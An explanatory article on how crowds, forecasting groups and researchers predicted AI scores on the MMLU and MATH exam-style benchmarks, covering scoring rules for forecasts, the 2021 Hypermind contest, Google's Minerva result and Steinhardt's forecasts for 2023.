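# Forecasts of AI Scores on Exam-Style Benchmarks, Compared with What Happened

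## Exam benchmarks and how a forecast of a score is judged

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, like those of a school, university or professional exam, on which researchers score AI systems by percentage correct. Because the questions and marking stay the same from year to year, the score is one of the few measures of AI progress that people can predict as a number and later check. Since 2021, forecasting crowds, professional forecasters and AI researchers have made many such predictions, most often about two benchmarks, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and MATH. The forecasts for 2022 were badly wrong, but some later ones came close. How bad a miss was depends on what the tests required and how much uncertainty the forecaster stated beforehand.

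### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because language models had caught up with humans on earlier tests within about a year of each test's release. Those tests mostly covered skills that almost every child has, and MMLU was meant to cover subjects that people must study instead. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (an admission test for American graduate schools) and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

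This invented question is in the style of the high-school macroeconomics set: "A central bank sells government bonds on the open market. What is the most likely short-run effect? (A) Bank reserves rise and interest rates fall. (B) Bank reserves fall and interest rates rise. (C) Both rise. (D) Both fall." The answer is B. In the usual set-up, the prompt starts with up to five solved questions from the same subject, and the letter the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

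The human reference scores are rough, although they are reported to one decimal place. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, got 34.5% right. The expert figure, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they had no such data. No one took the whole test and scored 89.8%, and the figure is closer to what a panel of specialists would score if each answered questions in their own field.

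Models in 2020 were far below that level. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 43.9%, while its versions with 13 billion or fewer did no better than chance. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question sets, reached 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost" and thought it unclear whether larger models alone would solve it. They worried that there would be too little data, because by the estimates of the day a model ten times larger needed about five times as much text, and people have written far less about esoteric branches of knowledge than about everyday life. They also trained a model called RoBERTa on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, but its score on professional law rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%. RoBERTa had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's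 parameters, however, so the experiment was weak evidence about large models. Leading models now exceed 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

### MATH

The second benchmark, MATH, leaves almost no room for lucky guesses because its questions are not multiple choice. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, and set aside 5,000 of them as the test. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. An invented example is "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4?" The system must produce the final answer, here 10, and a program compares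 it with the official one, ignoring trivial differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. The program does not check the reasoning, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number earns full credit.

For comparison with humans, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who reached 90% had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through arithmetic slips. Each problem was worth five points, so luck in which ones were drawn could easily move a score by ten. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. A commenter on *Language models surprised us*, a Planned Obsolescence essay on forecasts of AI progress, downloaded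 the dataset and judged many of the problems, perhaps most, to be routine. If so, the hour limit explains much of the students' trouble. The range of 40 to 90% is best taken as a rough estimate of how able students do under time pressure.

Success on the MATH benchmark looked distant in 2021, when the best model in the MATH paper scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, after extra training on mathematics. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and the version with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, reaching 40% would take some 26 further tenfold increases, or a model with about 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

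The extrapolation's arithmetic is sound, but the forecast was fragile because it took a trend measured over slightly more than one factor of ten in model size, extended it across 26 more, and held everything except size constant. The paper acknowledged this by making its conclusion depend on current methods. Its own experiments suggested that other things could matter more than size. Pretraining on a corpus of mathematics exercises assembled for the paper raised a model with 0.1 billion parameters to the level of one with 13 billion that had not seen the corpus. But in another experiment, making the best model write out a solution before answering lowered its accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes derailed the later steps. The paper expected written working to help once models made fewer such mistakes, but gave no date.

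### Stating and settling a forecast

A full forecast of a benchmark score is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of possible scores. A single number, such as a prediction that the best score on MATH next June will be 40%, doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be by a score of 50%. The median and the 90% interval are common summaries of the distribution in the literature. The forecaster considers the outcome equally likely to fall above or below the median. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the forecaster expects it to contain the outcome nine times in ten.

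Crowd-forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Hypermind combine many people's probability curves into one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, co-wrote both benchmark papers and commissioned forecasts on the benchmarks. He noted in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that Hypermind's interface limited the spread participants could enter on some questions, so their published intervals may have been narrower than the ranges they really believed.

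Resolving a forecasting question means determining its answer under rules stated in advance. Most questions about MMLU and MATH asked for the best reported score, meaning the highest accuracy anyone had credibly claimed for an eligible system by a given date, often 30 June. The developer did not have to release the system, but the result had to appear in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel. For MATH, developers could train a system in any way that did not use the test problems, and the system could write out its working before answering. For MMLU, developers could not train a system specifically on the benchmark's data. A public leaderboard settled doubtful cases for MMLU, and Steinhardt settled those for MATH, although he later entered forecasts of his own.

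A best reported score never falls, a single team can raise it by a large amount, and a strong system does not affect it unless someone publishes the result. The score also depends on which results are eligible. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) described a method for choosing among a model's candidate solutions that improved performance on MATH by about 10%. The result did not count because the method's developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Readers of the same post argued about a later result of 84.3%, which a version of GPT-4 had reached by running code. The text of the Metaculus question did not forbid this, but a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators. One commenter, who had helped to collect the students' scores, defended the ban on the grounds that the students had worked by hand and that a program can try a thousand candidate answers,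 which makes many AIME problems easy. The same commenter had no objection to calculators on MMLU, since many of its source exams allow them.

### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of a forecast's error is the distance between its median and the outcome, in percentage points, but this ignores the rest of the forecast distribution. The outcome's percentile, which is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual score, uses more of the distribution. A percentile of 50 means the outcome matched the median, and 99 means it was far higher than expected.

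Over many questions, the percentiles show how well calibrated a forecaster is, meaning how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain about nine in ten outcomes, with the misses split evenly above and below. Very vague forecasts can also be calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim as the greatest sharpness (the narrowest distributions) that calibration permits. A single question is weak evidence of calibration, because even a perfect forecaster should see an outcome above the 99th percentile once in a hundred questions. Results on MMLU and MATH in the same year are also not independent, since one new model can raise both records.

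A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, and it should not let forecasters improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 70% chance of passing a given mark by June, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the system passes and 0 if it does not. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is instead the squared distance, known as the Brier score, stating 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 100% still gives 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤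 S(P, Q), where S is the expected penalty, Q is what the forecaster believes and P is anything else they might report.

For a forecast in the form of an interval, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a proper rule called the interval score. With lower end l, upper end u, outcome y, and α as the probability left outside the interval, it is

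IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l,

IS = (u − l) if y lies inside, and

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

A lower interval score is better. The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty of 2/α for each point by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point outside adds 20 to the score.

Two invented forecasts of a benchmark score both have a median of 40%. One has a narrow 90% interval of 32 to 48, and the other has a wide 90% interval of 15 to 65. The outcome is 60%, so both medians miss by 20 points. The narrow forecast scores 16 + 20 × (60 − 48) = 256, and lower scores are better. The wide one scores 50, its width, because its interval contains the outcome. If the outcome had been 40%, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with 16 against 50.

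Two other proper scoring rules use the forecast's whole probability curve. The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the height of that curve at the outcome y. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, which adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve F and a step from 0 to 1 at y. The table applies all three rules to the example, treating the forecasts as bell curves with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points and ignoring the small probability outside 0 to 100%.

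| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the outcome, if 60% | 99.997 | 91 |
| Interval score, if 60% | 256 | 50 |
| Logarithmic score, if 60% | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| CRPS, if 60% | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Interval score, if 40% | 16 | 50 |
| Logarithmic score, if 40% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| CRPS, if 40% | 1.2 | 3.5 |

All three rules score the wide forecast better when the outcome is high and the narrow one better when the outcome is at the median, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a confident miss. The CRPS is in percentage points and grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so its penalty is mild. The logarithmic score, on which Metaculus bases its scoring, has no upper limit on the penalty. Higher scores are better on Metaculus, and according to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened scores minus infinity.

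The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two forecasts when the outcome is far in the tail. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and the other on 80 with a narrower spread, when the true count is 190. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score because its wider spread gave more probability to values that high, while the second does better on a score averaged over many intervals because its centre was closer to the true count. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only across the same set of forecasting situations. Predicting a June record in May of the same year is easier than predicting it two years earlier.

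## The 2021 Hypermind contest on MMLU and MATH

The best-known forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores come from a contest that Steinhardt's research group commissioned from Hypermind in 2021. By the first deadline, in June 2022, the best reported MATH score was four times the crowd's median forecast, and the best MMLU score was also above the crowd's 90% interval.

### How the contest worked

Steinhardt's group asked six questions, which he discussed in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post of 18 August 2021 on his blog Bounded Regret. Two were about the computing power that countries and organizations would devote to AI, and four were about scores on MMLU, MATH and two computer vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can name the action in short videos of people handling everyday objects. The other vision benchmark measures adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10,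 a set of small pictures in ten classes. The score is the percentage of pictures that a system still classifies correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it. Neither vision benchmark is exam-style, but they help show whether the crowd misjudged AI in general or language models in particular.

For each benchmark, participants gave probability distributions for the best reported score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September, nine months before the first of those dates.

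Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, paid for the contest. Its published grants include a $147,180 contract with Hypermind for forecasts on AI development, which probably covered this contest. If so, about a fifth of the money went to prizes. Hypermind offered $5,000 for each of the six questions, or $30,000 in all. It divided the total among the four target years, from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025.

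Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70 and calculated an average payout of about $20 per person for each benchmark and year. The 2022 forecasts paid less. If Hypermind split that year's $3,000 evenly between questions, each was worth $500, or about $8 per participant. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on other platforms, took part and reports in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he ranked 70th of 146 in the 2022 round. The total number of entrants was therefore higher than Steinhardt's figure, perhaps because many people answered only some of the questions.

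Sources describe the forecasters' skill differently. Steinhardt called them professional forecasters, and Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, which is probably too generous. As far as Lifland could tell, anyone could sign up. Steinhardt later guessed that without Open Philanthropy's money he would have gone to Good Judgment, a company that specializes in superforecasters, and he did not assume that its forecasters and Hypermind's were equally good.

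### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's median forecast | Best reported score | Outcome minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052). The true chance is higher because the MATH and MMLU records tend to rise together, so the number of misses is weak evidence against the crowd. The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence because, as Planned Obsolescence points out, the crowd had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20%.

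Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the median forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' abilities were growing faster than their safety. But the shortfall was 3.8 points, well within the crowd's expected range, which is too small to conclude much from. The two vision results are more useful as a control. The same people, using the same interface and competing for the same prizes, came within four points on both, so the forecasting problem was specific to the language benchmarks.

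How much progress the crowd expected on MMLU depends on what it thought the record was in 2021, and sources give different starting points. Planned Obsolescence uses 44%, GPT-3's score with a few solved examples in the prompt. UnifiedQA had already reached 48.9% in 2020. The official leaderboard, copied on Ecosyste.ms, also lists 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training.

The forecasters most likely saw a record score just under 50%. While the contest was running, Lifland wrote that the record was 49.8%, which looks like UnifiedQA's 48.9% with two digits swapped. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* remembered that Hypermind showed forecasters a plot of current scores. They are less likely to have seen the 53.9% score. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) dates that score to July 2020, before MMLU existed, so the date must be GPT-3's own,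 and someone may have run the test much later.

MMLU scores most likely started at 48.9%. From there, the crowd expected a gain of 8.2 points by June 2022, and the actual gain was 18.6, a little over twice as much. If the starting score was 43.9%, the crowd expected 13.2 points and the gain was 23.6. If it was 53.9%, the crowd expected 3.2 points and the gain was 13.6. The forecast was 10.4 points too low in each case, but the crowd anticipated more than half of the gain from the lowest starting score and less than a quarter from the highest.

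MMLU scores passed the crowd's median within ten weeks of the contest's close. On 8 December 2021, DeepMind published Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that scored 60.0%. DeepMind's Chinchilla followed on 29 March 2022 with 67.5%. It had only a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on far more text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by between 7.4 and 7.8 points in each of the leaderboard's four subject groups (humanities, social sciences, science and mathematics, and the rest). This even gain suggests a better general model rather than a trick for passing exams.

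The contest's timing was unlucky in this respect. Steinhardt's list of language models that set records across a broad range of tests has GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA in the spring of 2020, and then nothing for a year and a half. Forecasters made their predictions in August and September 2021, near the end of that gap. Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM then came out within five months of one another.

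### Minerva

The MATH record, by contrast, stayed at about 7% until 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, when Google researchers published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Luck therefore accounts for much of how bad the 2022 forecast looks. Better luck would not have helped the crowd for long, though, because its median forecast for June 2023 was only 21%.

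Google built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, by Steinhardt and his students, examines how much each of Google's changes contributed. Google continued PaLM's training on scientific papers and on web pages that contain mathematics. Programs that collect web pages for training had often discarded formulas, so earlier models were trained on a good deal of mathematical writing with the formulas missing. Google's program kept them. The new collection contained 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 5% of the size of PaLM's original training data, and Minerva was trained on 26 billion of them.

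Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few problems with full solutions, and the model solves the new problem in the same way. In 2021, writing out solutions before answering had lowered models' scores on MATH, but by April 2022 models were good enough to benefit from it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score by about 40 points.

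The largest gain that Steinhardt's group could isolate came from voting. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem, and a program took the most common final answer. Suppose that a model attempts the earlier example, "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4?", 100 times. It gets the correct answer, 10, in 33 attempts, and the other 67 are spread over a dozen wrong numbers, none appearing more than 15 times. The vote therefore selects 10, even though a single attempt would be right only about a third of the time. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers seldom match.

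Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. Without it, the model would have scored about 33%, more than twice the crowd's median and well above the 20% that the crowd had considered nearly impossible. Size mattered less than voting, as a version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored about 43%, only 7 points below the full model.

The smaller Minerva thus passed 40% with fewer than 10^11 parameters, far below the roughly 10^35 extrapolated in the original MATH paper. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that large gains would need new methods, but those methods turned out to be easy and quick to find. When the contest opened, the published results on MATH came from GPT-2 with extra training and from GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt. Nobody had yet reported MATH results for a model that used voting or was trained on a large supply of properly formatted mathematics.

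Minerva also beat Chinchilla on the 19 MMLU subjects in science and mathematics, scoring 75.0% with voting compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. But Chinchilla kept the record for the benchmark as a whole, so the official MMLU result for June 2022 somewhat understates what the best systems could do combined.

### The crowd's forecasts for 2023 to 2025

The 2021 crowd also predicted the record score on MATH for the following three years. The table compares the crowd's median forecasts with the best reported scores on both benchmarks.

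| Date | MATH: crowd's 2021 median | MATH: best reported score | MMLU: best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | | 6.9% | 48.9% (probable) |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| June 2024 | 31% | about 91% (estimate) | at least 86.4% |
| June 2025 | 52% | about 97% (on a sample of the test) | at least 92.3% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are settled, but those for the later dates are less firm. Metaculus ran its own version of the MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). When it closed in June 2025, the answers for 2024 and 2025 were still unresolved, and the crowd medians were 91.1% and 96.8%. By then developers mostly reported results on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the test, and the best reported score was at least 97.3%.

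Thompson's *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* (2024), a table of scores that he has since updated, lists 92.3% as the highest MMLU score in early 2025. He puts the practical ceiling at about 91% because some of the questions contain errors, so by 2025 MMLU could hardly distinguish between leading models. The entry for June 2024 repeats the 2023 record as a lower bound.

On MATH, the crowd's median forecast was 49 points too low for 2023, about 60 too low for 2024 and about 45 too low for 2025. The record rose by 43 points in the first year and by roughly 20 in each of the next two, after which it had little room left to rise. The crowd had expected slow gains at first and faster ones later, including 21 points in the final year.

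By June 2022 the MATH record was within two points of the crowd's median forecast for June 2025. A year later it was above the crowd's range for 2025, which was about 40% to 60%. If that range is a 90% interval, an outcome of 97% gives it an interval score of 20 + 20 × (97 − 60) = 760, where lower is better. A forecast of 0 to 100%, which rules nothing out, would have scored 100.

In August 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd was so optimistic. He was not sure that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, and he wrote that a system able to solve more than half of the problems would impress him. He also noted that the crowd's curve, if it continued, would reach about 80% by 2028, which he called "wild". The record probably passed that mark by mid-2024. Still, Steinhardt assumed that the crowd knew better than he did, and he told readers that he now expected more progress over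 the next four years than he had before.

Others were at least as doubtful. Jack Clark called MATH "unbeatable" in the headline when he introduced it in his newsletter, Import AI (2021). At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt had worried about this himself.

In 2022 Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse than the crowd. He said he had expected less progress than the crowd did, and that most of his colleagues expected less than he did. This is plausible, but no researcher, including Steinhardt, had written down a number in advance. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he explained that he had based his view of expert opinion on informal hallway conversations, and that researchers might do better when they made formal predictions.

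### Poor forecasters or surprising progress

If this crowd was bad at forecasting, its errors are weak evidence about how predictable AI progress was. Steinhardt listed the low pay, the limits of the interface and a possible lack of skill as reasons for doubt, and he returned to the subject in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning.

The pay was certainly too low to buy much research, since eight or even twenty dollars does not cover the time it takes to read the MATH paper. Lifland thought the fixed prize pool was another problem, because anyone who shared a good argument helped rivals win the money. He linked to his own reasoning when he entered his forecasts, but found very little discussion on the question pages. Without much discussion, forecasters had little chance to correct one another's guesses before they were averaged.

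Better pay did not produce a better forecast in the one case that allows a comparison. Steinhardt paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their track record and interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They entered their forecast in Elicit, which let them give the distribution any shape. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance that any system would score higher in 2026. The Hypermind forecasters, who were paid less, were more optimistic, with a median forecast of 52% for 2025.

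Their forecast for 2022 would have been even further off. A record score cannot go down, so a consistent forecaster must think a score above 50.3% at least as unlikely in 2022 as in 2026. In a 2022 forecast, 50.3% would therefore be at the 75th percentile or higher, and in practice much higher, because forecasters expected progress over the four years between the two dates.

The interface was more at fault, at least for MMLU. Hypermind capped the spread of forecasts, and the cap varied between questions for no reason Lifland could see. In his notes on the MMLU question, he asked why the maximum was so low. He asked readers to focus mainly on his medians, because he would have made all of his distributions substantially wider if he could. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU outcome if he had been free to choose its width,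 and he thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

A simple calculation supports him. On a bell curve centred on the crowd's MMLU median of 57.1%, a standard deviation of only 6.3 points would put the outcome, 67.5%, at the 95th percentile, the top of a 90% interval. That is modest uncertainty for a benchmark less than two years old. The outcome may therefore have fallen outside the crowd's 90% interval partly because of the software, though the median was still 10 points too low.

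The same defence does not work for MATH. A bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to put 50.3% at its 95th percentile, which would put 29% of its probability below zero. The forecast needed a different shape, with most of the probability near the current score and a long tail above it. Suppose a forecaster had given an 85% chance to slow progress, with a score around 12%, and a 15% chance to a breakthrough, with a score around 45%. With standard deviations of 4 and 15 points, the combined forecast would have a median of about 13%, almost the same as the crowd's, and would put 50.3% at roughly its 95th percentile.

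Metaculus lets forecasters combine curves in this way, but Hypermind did not. Lifland said he would have given more weight to high scores with that option. But he admitted he had not used all the width Hypermind did allow on the MATH question, and he thought it 90% likely that the outcome would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. His record on Metaculus suggests he was right to blame himself. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he found that results he had considered very unlikely had also happened too often there, and concluded that the tails of his distributions were too short on average.

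The cap could not by itself have lowered the medians, but a display of current scores might have. The participant who remembered seeing these scores plotted on the screen suspected that less informed forecasters anchored on them, starting from 6.9% and adjusting upwards by too little. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the fact that the crowd predicted more progress than people who knew the benchmark well did.

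Lifland is the clearest example of such a person. He ranked first on INFER, a forecasting platform where about 50 professionals competed in 2021, and ninth on Metaculus. Yet he expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset and thought Steinhardt deferred too much to a crowd that anyone could join. Steinhardt reported in 2022 that the MATH score of 50.3% was even more of an outlier under Lifland's forecast than under the crowd's. Lifland pointed out that Steinhardt had illustrated this with a chart for the wrong question, but added that his forecast looked hardly better on the right chart and had been quite poor.

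Lifland said he missed on both benchmarks because he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew them to language models, and because he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. Owain Evans, commenting on Steinhardt's results, argued that everyone's MATH forecasts should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, because so few people had tried the benchmark. He acknowledged that this was easy to say afterwards.

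Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may share much of their reasoning, which would make them weaker evidence than two independent forecasts. But they still make it hard to attribute the crowd's MATH miss to carelessness, because forecasters with good records and an interest in AI expected even less progress than the crowd did. Samotsvety's forecasters were also properly paid and could choose any distribution.

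Steinhardt later judged the Hypermind participants more harshly than he had at first. He said they seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough, but he maintained that the skilled forecasters he had consulted as a check were also surprised. The next round's MMLU results support his criticism, since Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on a question that Metaculus forecasters predicted well.

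## Forecasts made in July 2022 for June 2023

After the 2022 miss, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to write down their own forecasts and learn from the results. He published his on 17 July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, giving probability distributions for the best reported scores on MATH and MMLU on 30 June 2023. Both outcomes fell near the middle of his distributions.

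Steinhardt published his reasoning along with the numbers, so readers can check the steps as well as the result. In about an hour of one research group meeting, the group listed considerations, looked up figures, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

### The MATH forecast

Minerva had just raised the MATH record from 6.9% to 50.3%. The group mainly asked how many easy improvements remained, and Steinhardt gave a rough estimate for each.

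| Possible improvement | Estimated gain, in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among a model's solutions | 8 easy to imagine, up to 25 possible |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 |
| A base model trained on more text for its size | about 4 |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | about 2 |
| Better collection and processing of web pages | small |

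The upper figure of 25 points for choosing solutions comes from tests of the smaller Minerva. When it wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct and soundly reasoned on 68% or more of the problems. Voting gave the right answer on only 43%, so a perfect method of choosing would have added about 25 points without changing the model.

The 4 points for a better-trained base model are a rougher guess. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla implied that Google had trained PaLM, the model behind Minerva, on too little text for its size. Steinhardt judged that a model trained like Chinchilla was about as good as a PaLM-style model four times larger. The full Minerva was 8.7 times larger than the smaller one and scored 7 points higher, so a fourfold increase in size might add about 4 points.

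The more easily imagined gains in the table add up to more than 20 points, but Steinhardt did not expect all of them. Assuming that Google or another large organization tried to improve on Minerva, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, which would raise the record to 71%. His 25th percentile was a gain of 14 points and his 80th was 28.

He then made a second estimate from the past rate of progress. Between March 2021 and June 2022 the record had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month, and at that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a huge first gain, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast as before, which again gave 71%. The agreement between the two estimates gives only limited support to the forecast, because the monthly rate comes from just two scores, with no published progress between them, and the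 60% was a judgement.

The group also looked at Minerva's mistakes. About 30% were calculation errors, which lowered its score by around 15 points and seemed fairly easy to fix.

All of this assumed that someone would publish an advance, and Steinhardt estimated the chance that nobody would. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that 1.1 major papers on mathematics appeared per year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. He doubled this to 12% because slow years for the two would probably coincide, and because the developers of a new language model might not test it on MATH or use Minerva's methods.

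He combined these estimates by intuition and got a median of 71%. The Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, so he raised his to 73%. He set the 10th percentile of his final forecast at 55%, the 33rd at 66%, the 80th at 84% and the 90th at 90%.

### The MMLU forecast

More teams had worked on MMLU than on MATH and progress had been steadier, so Steinhardt relied more on the past rate. The record had risen by 0.8 to 2.5 points a month, depending on the period. He settled on 1.2, which is also the average from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. He expected less slowing than on MATH, because researchers had already made the big early gains on MMLU, and assumed progress would be 75% as fast as before. Over a year, this gives a gain of 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points.

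The starting point mattered as much as the rate. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva had beaten it on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A system with Minerva's scores on those and Chinchilla's on the rest would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. No such system existed, so Google or DeepMind would have had to train one. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance.

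Starting from 74.2%, he guessed that other easy improvements would add 5 points, bringing the score to 79.2%. Adding a year's progress at the discounted past rate instead gave 85%. The 85% figure may count some progress twice, because it adds the usual yearly gain on top of the kind of jump that past gains consisted of. He leaned towards 83%, then allowed an 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear and the score would stay at or below 74.2%. His final median was 82%, with a 25th percentile of 77% and a 75th of 89%. The Metaculus forecast was similar, so he left his unchanged.

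### How the forecasts compared

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), reported the score that was the MATH record in June 2023, 69.6%. The MMLU record was 86.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-4. The MATH record fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU record fell at the 66th.

| | MATH median | Error, in points | MMLU median | Error, in points |
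|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 3.4 too high | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 too high | about 83% | about 3.4 too low |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 5.5 too low | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, though neither did better on the medians. The two sets of forecasts were not fully independent, since he had moved his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's. His original MATH median of 71% was slightly closer to the outcome.

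The Metaculus medians in the table date from July 2022. The median for 2023 on Metaculus' question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6% at closing, which was almost exactly right, but forecasters had known GPT-4's score for months by then.

Steinhardt acknowledged that two good results are weak evidence of skill. The evidence is even weaker because both records relied on GPT-4, which Lightman and colleagues had given extra training on mathematics. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, both forecasts would probably have looked too high.

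Steinhardt's forecasts were also wide. His 80% interval for MATH ran from 55 to 90%, which is 70% of the range between the existing record and a perfect score. A forecaster who knew only the two records, and spread the probability evenly from each record up to 100%, would have had medians of 75% for MATH and 84% for MMLU. The outcomes would have fallen at the 39th and 58th percentiles. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, this forecast gets about 3.9 on MATH and 3.5 on MMLU. Steinhardt gets about 3.7 and 3.3, if his probability is spread evenly between his stated percentiles. His hour of work therefore produced a forecast only slightly better than one based on the records alone. He differed from the crowd of 2021 mostly in his willingness to treat another very large gain as normal.

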